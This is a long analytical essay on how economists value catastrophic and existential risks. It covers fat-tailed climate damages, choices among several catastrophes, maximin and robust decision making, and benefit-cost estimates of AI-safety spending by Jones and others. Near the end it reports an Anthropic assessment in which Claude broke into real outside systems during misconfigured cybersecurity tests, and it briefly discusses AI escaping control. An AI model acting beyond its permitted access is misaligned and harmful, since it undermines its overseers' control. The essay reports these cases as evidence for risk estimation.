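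Nordhaus's most useful suggestion is a test of whether the tail determines a decision. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They first ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years and get a distance of 100 metres. Then they include the 1,000-year earthquake, the 10,000-year one and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, they can trust it. If it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, their choice of cut-off is determining the distance.

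Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can be done about the very worst outcome, it is equally bad under every option and shouldn't affect the choice between them. In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concluded that no universal rule determines when benefit-cost analysis applies.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a related reply in the same year, arguing that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable as people get poorer. If its value has any upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. In Weitzman's own figures for greenhouse gases reaching 700 parts per million, warming of at least 5°C has a 25% chance with the fat tail and a 29% chance with the thin one. Only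 higher temperatures are more likely with the fat tail, which gives warming of at least 10°C a 3.2% chance, compared with 0.1% for the thin tail. An analyst who thinks 10°C would be little worse than 5°C should therefore worry more about the thin-tailed case.

Weitzman had in fact put a cap on the losses himself. He assumed a level of consumption so low that civilisation ends, and set it using a number *λ*, a kind of value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. For one person, he took the value of a statistical life to be about 100 times yearly consumption. For civilisation he thought *λ* should be much larger, and tried 1,000. (Charles Jones later used a similar utility function to study AI risk.) When *η* is 2, the largest share of consumption that society would give up to remove a probability *q* of the end is

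Share = *qλ* ÷ (1 + *qλ*)

| *λ* | *q* = 0.5% | *q* = 1 in 10,000 | *q* = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 99% | 50% |

These shares ignore discounting. They are no longer infinite, but the share for the 1-in-10,000 risk ranges from a modest tax to nearly everything, depending on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Wages in dangerous jobs can give some idea of what people will pay for their own safety, but there is no comparable market for the survival of civilisation.

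Weitzman's later calculation has the same weakness. He treated 10°C of warming as the death of humanity and valued a life at 200 years of income. Using a fat-tailed distribution, which gives a 4.8% chance of such warming at greenhouse gas levels of 800 parts per million, he found that a person should pay about ten years' income to avoid those levels. With a thin-tailed distribution, the chance is 0.64% and the payment falls to a little over one year's income.

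He thought policy should lean towards the fat tail even if it has only an even chance of being right. If one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is essential and another says it is unnecessary, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than wrongly buying it. This is a good reason to buy some insurance, but it doesn't settle how much. Applied strictly, the argument would also give the most influence to whoever proposed the fattest tail.

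### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes other than climate change included pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and he suggested that each might deserve its own estimate. But separate estimates aren't enough, because Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that averting one catastrophe changes what it is worth paying to avert another.

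In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless averted, and each would halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% later. When *η* is 2, welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later).

| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
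| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remains. Averting either one at a cost of 35% therefore passes an ordinary benefit-cost test, but the best policy is to avert only one. After paying for one, people are poorer and any further sacrifice hurts them more, so they would give up at most a third of their remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than it would cost.

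If society faced only one catastrophe, averting it would not be worth this price, since society would pay at most 33%. The second threat makes the future poorer, so whatever can be saved of it is more valuable.

For the general case, Martin and Pindyck turn each cost and benefit into a change in utility. If averting a catastrophe costs a share *τ* of consumption for good, and society would pay at most a share *w*, then

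*K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of all the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

Benefits add but costs multiply, so each project makes the next harder to justify. If society has already decided to avert one catastrophe with benefit *B*₁, averting a second with benefit *B*₂ and cost *K*₂ is worthwhile only if *B*₂ ÷ *K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁.

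Suppose one large catastrophe has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| The large one | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| The large one and a smaller one | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 | 1.37 |
| Both smaller ones | 2.2 ÷ 1.563 | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one. But if it can avert several, the best policy does not include averting the large one, so a government that starts with it and keeps adding projects never reaches that policy. The only reliable method is to compare every combination of projects.

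They also tried the rule on seven real threats, using what they call rough numbers:

| Threat | Cost (% of consumption) | Most society would pay, *η* = 2 | Avert? | Most society would pay, *η* = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe virus | 2 | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
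| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven threats pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, but neither list includes all of them. Climate moves from "no" to "yes" because it is a rare threat with a large impact (an assumed 0.4% chance a year and an average loss of 20% of consumption), and greater risk aversion gives large losses more weight.

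The particular choices deserve little weight. The figures for terrorism are guesses by a few experts, and the model assumes that no catastrophe has a tail fat enough to make expected losses infinite, so it does not address Weitzman's problem. The interaction between projects matters mainly when they are expensive, and a telescope to look for asteroids costs too little to make the world noticeably poorer. But small projects can add up. If there are many threats that each cost 1.5% of consumption to avert, and society would pay 2% to avert each, it should avert about 17 of them when *η* is 2 and only 6 when *η* is 4.

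### Deciding without credible probabilities

All these calculations need a probability for each catastrophe. When nobody can supply a credible one, regulators can fall back on break-even analysis. Other approaches try to do without probabilities, at least at the start. This invented case shows how they differ, with losses in trillions of dollars:

| Option | Threat isn't real | Threat is real | Threat isn't real and the remedy backfires |
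|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Limited precautions | 5 | 200 | 5 |
| Drastic remedy | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |

The simplest rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it favours the limited precautions, since their worst outcome is a loss of $200 trillion. If the analyst hadn't thought of the last column, maximin would favour the drastic remedy instead.

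Maximin ignores probability, so a one-in-a-trillion chance that the remedy backfires counts as much as a one-in-three chance. It also handles tiny risks of vast harm badly. If the chance that the threat is real is one in a million, doing nothing has an expected loss of $1 billion, yet maximin still requires spending $5 trillion. It would also have required closing the Brookhaven collider because of a possibility that physicists thought negligible.

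The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, following John Rawls, would use maximin only when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum, and the other options could end in outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. This excludes the most far-fetched cases, but deciding what is realistic requires judging how probable the outcomes are.

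Cass Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle keeps more of benefit-cost analysis than stronger versions do. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he proposed a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", under which regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcomes even when they can't say how likely those are. They may spend more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. But they still have to consider what the precaution costs and what risks it creates. Sunstein has long criticised stronger versions because action and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both.

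Sunstein's principle would justify spending somewhat more than $60 million a year to avoid Posner's collider risk, but it contains no formula for how much more. It is more useful when remedies are themselves dangerous, because it requires regulators to consider those dangers. Weitzman wanted serious research into putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet as an emergency measure against runaway warming, but warned that the side effects were largely unknown. He also noted that carbon dioxide buried underground might escape. A regulator following Sunstein would count these dangers alongside the danger of warming. But if both look catastrophic and neither has a credible probability, the principle provides no way to choose between them.

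Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, leaves the argument about probabilities until last. It is designed for deep uncertainty, when people can't agree even on the right model. The analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Officials and others with a stake in the decision propose strategies and agree what would count as failure.
2. A computer runs each strategy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
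3. Analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the strategy to cope with those conditions, often by adding steps to take later if warning signs appear.
5. The decision makers judge whether the conditions are likely enough to justify the extra cost.

RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan worked well in many futures, but it became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply, less water than usual soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced its imported supplies. Managers could see this without agreeing on a rainfall forecast. They could also compare ways to protect the plan, such as saving more water early, or monitoring supplies and investing later if those ran short.

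In the invented case above, the limited precautions beat doing nothing if the chance of a real threat is above about 0.6%. If that chance is 10%, the drastic remedy is better still, provided its chance of backfiring is below about 0.7%. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree on whether they are above or below these thresholds.

The method is harder to apply to extinction. A water agency can adjust its plan after a few dry years, but a strategy that relies on warning signs is no use against a disaster that comes without any. Analysts also have to decide which futures to simulate. Leaving out the extreme ones can make a strategy look robust, just as it can make a hazard look small on a risk register. Including a future in which every strategy fails doesn't help analysts choose between them, and if only the most expensive strategy works in that future, officials must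 again ask how likely it is.

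## Benefit-cost estimates of spending on AI risk

Economists have applied benefit-cost analysis to AI risk even though its probability is a matter of judgement. In the best-known attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford University asked what share of yearly GDP a society should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely. He concluded that at least 1% would be justified in most of the cases he examined.

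Jones starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the analogy is only suggestive. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas it is much less clear which spending would reduce AI risk.

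His second argument uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million per life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of income a year. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and spending might remove only a little of it.

### Jones's model

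In the model, one typical person stands for everybody. For a period of about ten years, people divide their income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, the danger is over and people enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value of *V*. Future generations count for nothing. People choose *x* to maximise

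*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

where *u* is the utility of consumption and *β* discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. Jones rearranges this condition as

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million equals about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. Jones picks what he considers low values for all three. With an elasticity of 0.01, 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, or roughly 1.8% of GDP.

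The full calculation depends on how spending reduces the risk. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and each further year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

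He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2%, the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

### When the best spending is zero

The first dollar spent on safety removes more risk than any later one. If even that dollar isn't worth spending, the best budget is zero. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

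effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline. The period lasts 10 years. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. With ten fewer years left to live and some discounting, a life is worth about 120 years of GDP per person. The removable risk is 0.5%, so willingness to pay is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6. The product of the three terms is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which seems well above the threshold of 1. Jones notes that it would fall below 1 if spending were a fifth as effective or if the risk were 0.1%.

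However, there is a problem with the factor of 10. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. By Jones's figures, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years' GDP, and this spending eliminates two thirds of it, a benefit worth 0.4 years' GDP. The cause appears to be inconsistent units. When Jones calculates how much risk the spending removes, income in the model stands for ten years' GDP, but when he values a life, it stands for one year's. The length of the period therefore multiplies the benefit but not the cost.

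Calculating in dollars gives the same answer. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $85,000 and, in the baseline, lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000.

Counting the cost in all ten years reduces the product from 3 to 0.3, or to about 0.42 without Jones's approximation. The baseline is then well below the threshold for spending, so the optimal amount to spend is zero. The table shows some of his cases with both ways of counting the cost.

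| Case | Jones's result (% of GDP a year) | With all ten years' costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5 | 4.9 |

With the flaw corrected, only one of the 12 cases that Jones tabulates, the one with a future generation, still justifies any spending. The proportion of simulations that justify spending would fall from 67% to roughly 15%, and average optimal spending would fall to well under 1% of GDP. The short calculation has the same flaw, and correcting it reduces the result from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. Jones's slides of August 2025 use the same equations. The economists Judith Chevalier and Danial Lashkari each wrote a discussion of the paper, and neither mentions the flaw.

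The right amount could still be more than zero. Jones chose a cautious 1% for the risk, while the median answer in the expert survey he cites was 5% or more. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year. Optimal spending rises above zero at a risk of about 2.4%, well within the range of expert opinion. All these figures depend on an assumption about effectiveness that no data supports.

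### What the money would buy

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari puts two question marks beside the elasticity of 0.01. At that value, the short calculation justifies spending about $1,000 per person a year, compared with about $14,000 in the baseline model. He still praises Jones for working on an important problem despite the lack of data.

Other economists have made very different assumptions. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) says that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In his scenario, which he fits to judgements by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a leading AI company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk in 2.9 months. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of American output removes only a quarter of the risk. If Gan's scenario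 is even roughly right, Jones greatly underestimates how much spending can reduce the risk.

Jones's formula may also understate the value of the first few billion dollars. In the formula, each dollar is only slightly less effective than the one before, but returns on a neglected problem often start high and fall quickly, as they do for the rare disease in the opening example. In that case, a modest budget could be well worth spending even if 15.8% of GDP would be far too much.

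Break-even analysis does not require a formula for how spending reduces risk, and its result is easier to debate than an elasticity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American. At $10 million per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. Jones's baseline formula implies a reduction of only 0.01 points. Still, 0.03 points is a modest target for a research programme of that size.

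The model leaves out a practical limit on the larger budgets, which is that there are not enough trained researchers or computers to use that much money at short notice. At 15.8% of GDP, the United States would spend about $4.9 trillion a year on safety. That share is some 16 times all American investment in AI in 2025, which Lashkari put at about 1% of GDP. Jones also makes a weaker claim that doesn't depend on finding a use for trillions. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't tell exactly what the right number is, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

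Much of the cost of reducing AI risk could be lost output from slower AI development rather than spending, just as the cost of fighting Covid-19 was mostly lost activity. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so the model's separation of safety spending from AI progress may not hold. Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to reduce the danger, and that it won't happen because AI is too valuable.

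Gans may be right about companies' incentives, but a company gains from its own progress and bears little of the risk to everyone else, so slowing down may still be worthwhile for society when it isn't for the company. In Gan's models, a company can also reduce risk without delaying new capabilities, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, doing this early reduces the services customers get during the period of rapid progress by 11.5%. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These results again depend on the fitted effectiveness of safety research.

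### Pricing everyone's death at once

Jones treats the loss from extinction as the sum of the deaths of everyone now alive. In his baseline, the change in risk is small enough for the value of a statistical life (VSL) to be a reasonable guide. At a risk of 10% or 20%, the VSL would be a worse guide because what people can afford limits what they would pay, though his utility function partly allows for this by making consumption more valuable as people give up more of it.

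Extinction may be worse than the same number of separate deaths because it also prevents future generations from existing. In the corrected model, counting just one of those generations was enough to justify spending again. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that don't kill people, such as an extreme concentration of power, which a value per death leaves out.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested Jones's value against what the United States spends on another extinction risk. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending on asteroid defence halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an impact would kill the population. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 expected lives:

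$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life

Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier suggests that people may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. A low budget shows what Congress was willing to pay, which may differ from what voters would choose if they understood the odds.

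Her other explanation applies to AI even if people do value their lives at $10 million. A country that deflects an asteroid or makes AI safer protects everyone, so each country would rather let another pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. Rivals might respond to American restraint on AI by taking more risks. The American VSL could therefore justify the spending without accurately predicting what any government will do.

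### One budget for many possible worlds

The 8.1% from Jones's simulations is an average of the best shares across simulations, each calculated for someone who already knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government has to set its budget before it knows either, so the average isn't the best budget for it.

To choose a budget under uncertainty, an analyst should compare each budget's average result across all the simulations. With Jones's equation as published, the best single share is about 10.6% of GDP. When all ten years' costs are counted, it falls to zero because the losses in the many simulations where spending isn't worthwhile outweigh the gains in the few where it is. The average of the best shares for each simulation remains slightly above zero. Finding out whether spending is worthwhile would be valuable, just as a trial is valuable to a health service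 unsure about a drug.

Lashkari suggests a more cautious approach called ambiguity aversion, which applies maximin to a range of possible probabilities. This justifies spending more if only the size of the risk is uncertain. But if the range includes the possibility that spending achieves nothing, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, and the resulting budget is again zero.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

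Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley start from a list of things to buy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the ordinary rules of American benefit-cost analysis already justify much more spending on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, without any appeal to future generations. Their argument has five steps:

1. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.
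2. A package of measures, including better vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
3. The package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. That would save 181,500 American lives on average (0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million), worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range.
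5. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, leaves $646 billion. The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6.

They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. With that figure, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit-cost ratio is over 20.

The 1% risk in the first step isn't used in the final calculation. It only makes the third step more believable, since a package can't remove more risk than exists. The result therefore depends most on the third step, which they support with a thought experiment instead of an estimate. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, and because they use low values for everything else, the package would still break even at about one in 1,600.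 But it is an assumption about effectiveness, like Jones's, and a far more optimistic one, since it implies about 22 times as much risk reduction per dollar as his baseline formula.

The package also includes very little spending on AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of $319.6 billion in itemised costs that are mostly for countering biological threats. The pandemic measures could pass a benefit-cost test on their protection against ordinary pandemics alone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. A good benefit-cost ratio for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about the value of its AI component.

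Judged separately, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate for the century would find that easy to believe. A skeptic could object that Ord's estimate covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including a loss of control that leaves most people alive, while the calculation counts only deaths. The two authors also acknowledge that the danger may come later than this decade.

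Their argument supports only a limited first round of spending. They expect returns to diminish steeply, partly because measures overlap, as bednets and house spraying do. If safer research practices and a monitoring network would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens, whichever is adopted second removes only half as much risk as the first. They see this limit on spending as an advantage, because voters would reject a policy that demanded huge sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

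### Growth against extinction

So far, AI has appeared only as a danger. Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI also makes them much richer. In the simplest version, society uses AI for *T* years. Each year consumption grows by 10%, and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk, which happens when

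value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10

Lashkari puts the value of a year of life today at about $250,000, or six times consumption. How soon the ratio of that value to consumption reaches 10 depends on *η*, which measures risk aversion.

| *η* | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
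| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When *η* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the last, so people keep gambling. When *η* is higher, people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption and have a lot to lose. Jones's own example, which has a single gamble instead of a yearly one, shows the same pattern, with a cut-off of 33% when *η* is 1 and 2% or less when it is 2 or 3.

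Longer lives change the result much more than extra goods do. Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, people would accept a 25% risk of extinction even when *η* is 3. He reasons that it makes no difference to a person whether they die of cancer or of AI, so only the total risk matters. That holds for someone who cares only about their own survival, but not for anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the same number of deaths from cancer.

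The result also depends on what happens without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of the model for readers in the effective altruism movement, adds ordinary economic growth and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks, because people who will get richer anyway have less to gain from taking them. The extension also lets society pause and work on safety, which the original model doesn't allow.

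Jones's two papers are consistent. The first is about whether to accept the risk, while the second assumes that AI is coming and considers how much to spend on making it safer. Someone who would accept a 33% risk for enormous wealth should still prefer to get the same wealth at a 20% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also weighs faster growth against extinction, and concludes that society greatly underinvests in AI safety.

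Both of Jones's papers leave open how an AI system with the wrong goals would behave. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models of this kind assume, without analysis of its incentives, that such a system would harm people. Gans similarly argues that AI would have no reason to kill humans as long as they value it too much to threaten it. If he is right, the probability of extinction should be lower, but economists can account for that by using a smaller number in the model.

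### Slower adoption when harm is permanent

The decision-maker in Jones's model knows the odds from the start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that such a society should adopt the technology gradually. Jones notes that the best policy can be to delay if the harm is irreversible.

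An invented example shows why. A technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings $1 trillion a year for 20 years. If it is dangerous, full adoption costs $10 trillion when society can withdraw it in time, and $100 trillion when the harm is permanent. Society learns whether the technology is safe after two years, either from outside research or only by using it. The table gives the expected benefits in trillions of dollars.

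| Policy | Harm can be undone, research reveals it | Harm is permanent, research reveals it | Harm is permanent, only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 17.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Wait two years | 16.2 | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| Use in a tenth of the economy for two years | 16.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Adopting immediately has a positive expected value in every column, so a simple benefit-cost test would approve it. But it is the best policy only when the harm can be undone. When the harm is permanent, society should wait if research can reveal the danger, and start small if only use can reveal it. Claxton and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for delaying a drug's approval when approval would rule out a trial.

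People disagree about how society will learn of AI's dangers, so Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for a rule that works reasonably well in any case. According to Gan, their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) finds that adapting the speed limit to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee.

Delay carries its own risks if the world is already dangerous. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have shown that faster progress can lower the total risk, for instance by bringing protective technology sooner. Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. One comes from having a powerful system in use and builds up every month, so a slower pace increases it. The other comes from each step to a more powerful system, and a slower pace doesn't change it. Slowing down makes people safer only if what they learn in the extra time reduces risk by more than the additional months of exposure add.

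Starting small works in the example because a tenth of the use does a tenth of the harm. Harm from misinformation or faulty medical advice may scale with use in this way, but harm from an AI system that could escape human control during testing would not, because it could occur before anyone had adopted the system.

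## What the other methods need before they can assess AI risk

A benefit-cost model of AI risk can use an assumed probability and an assumed effect of spending, as Jones's does. Most other methods need more than assumptions. Burden studies need data on deaths and illness that have already happened, and health services want evidence that a treatment works before they pay for it. Some evidence of these kinds now exists for AI, but it mostly covers misuse by people, with much less on systems that escape human control.

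### Counting incidents

Booth (2026) of TIME describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports on AI mishaps. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from the 108 listed in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor built from news articles. It holds about 19,565 "incidents and hazards", the newest from 2 December 2026.

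The OECD and the AI Incident Database count each incident once, so an attack that killed thousands would count the same as a lawsuit. One of the OECD's latest entries is a Dutch company's suit over the use of its product data to train ChatGPT. In September the AI Incident Database's homepage featured a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. To convert these entries into DALYs, someone would have to find out who was hurt in each incident, how badly, and how much of the harm would have happened without AI. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death to a single disease or injury, so AI could enter its tables only as a risk factor, like high blood pressure.

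Rising counts may also partly reflect growing attention from journalists. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyber attacks in which the attackers used or probably used AI, has 5 entries for 2023 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. Its compilers warn that these figures reflect what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. Only 57 of the 289 entries are supported by two or more independent publishers.

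A rate also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result enormously. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes searches of the company's records for cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three cases, or 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing else as serious, which makes the rate 1 in 120 million. All four cases happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, so neither rate is much use for estimating the risk in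 ordinary use.

Near misses might be more informative than past harm. Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at AI companies, most with no known real-world harm (cited in Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Nobody has a way to measure the chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe. If there were 20,000 incidents a year and that chance were one in a million, the yearly risk would be about 2%. If it were one in a billion, the yearly risk would be 0.002%.

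The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose AI has been in wide use for four years. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been 5%, the chance of having none by now would still be 81%, and even at 50% a year it would be 6%. The systems in use during those years were also weaker than the ones people are worried about.

### Asking people for a probability

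Researchers have therefore asked people to judge the probability directly. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power within the next 100 years. The mean was 14.4%. An analyst who gave every respondent equal weight would use the mean, which gives nearly three times the expected loss that the median would but depends heavily on a minority with very high answers.

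The wording of the question also affected the answers. When it covered all future AI advances and set no time limit, the median was again 5%. Other respondents were asked only about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so these answers are probably rough impressions. A ten-year model also can't use the 5% directly, because that question set no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, 5% comes to about 0.5% a decade, half of what Jones assumed, though the danger may well be concentrated in the next few decades.

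The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried a more demanding approach in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They recruited 80 experts on AI and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months, participants made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The median forecasts for AI were:

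| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. AI experts may overrate the importance of their own field, or people who worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in it. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, where assuming that things will mostly stay the same often works.

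The institute's 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, checked the forecasts that had come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. People with better short-term records did not have systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's figure. They do suggest that both groups' 2022 forecasts need updating.

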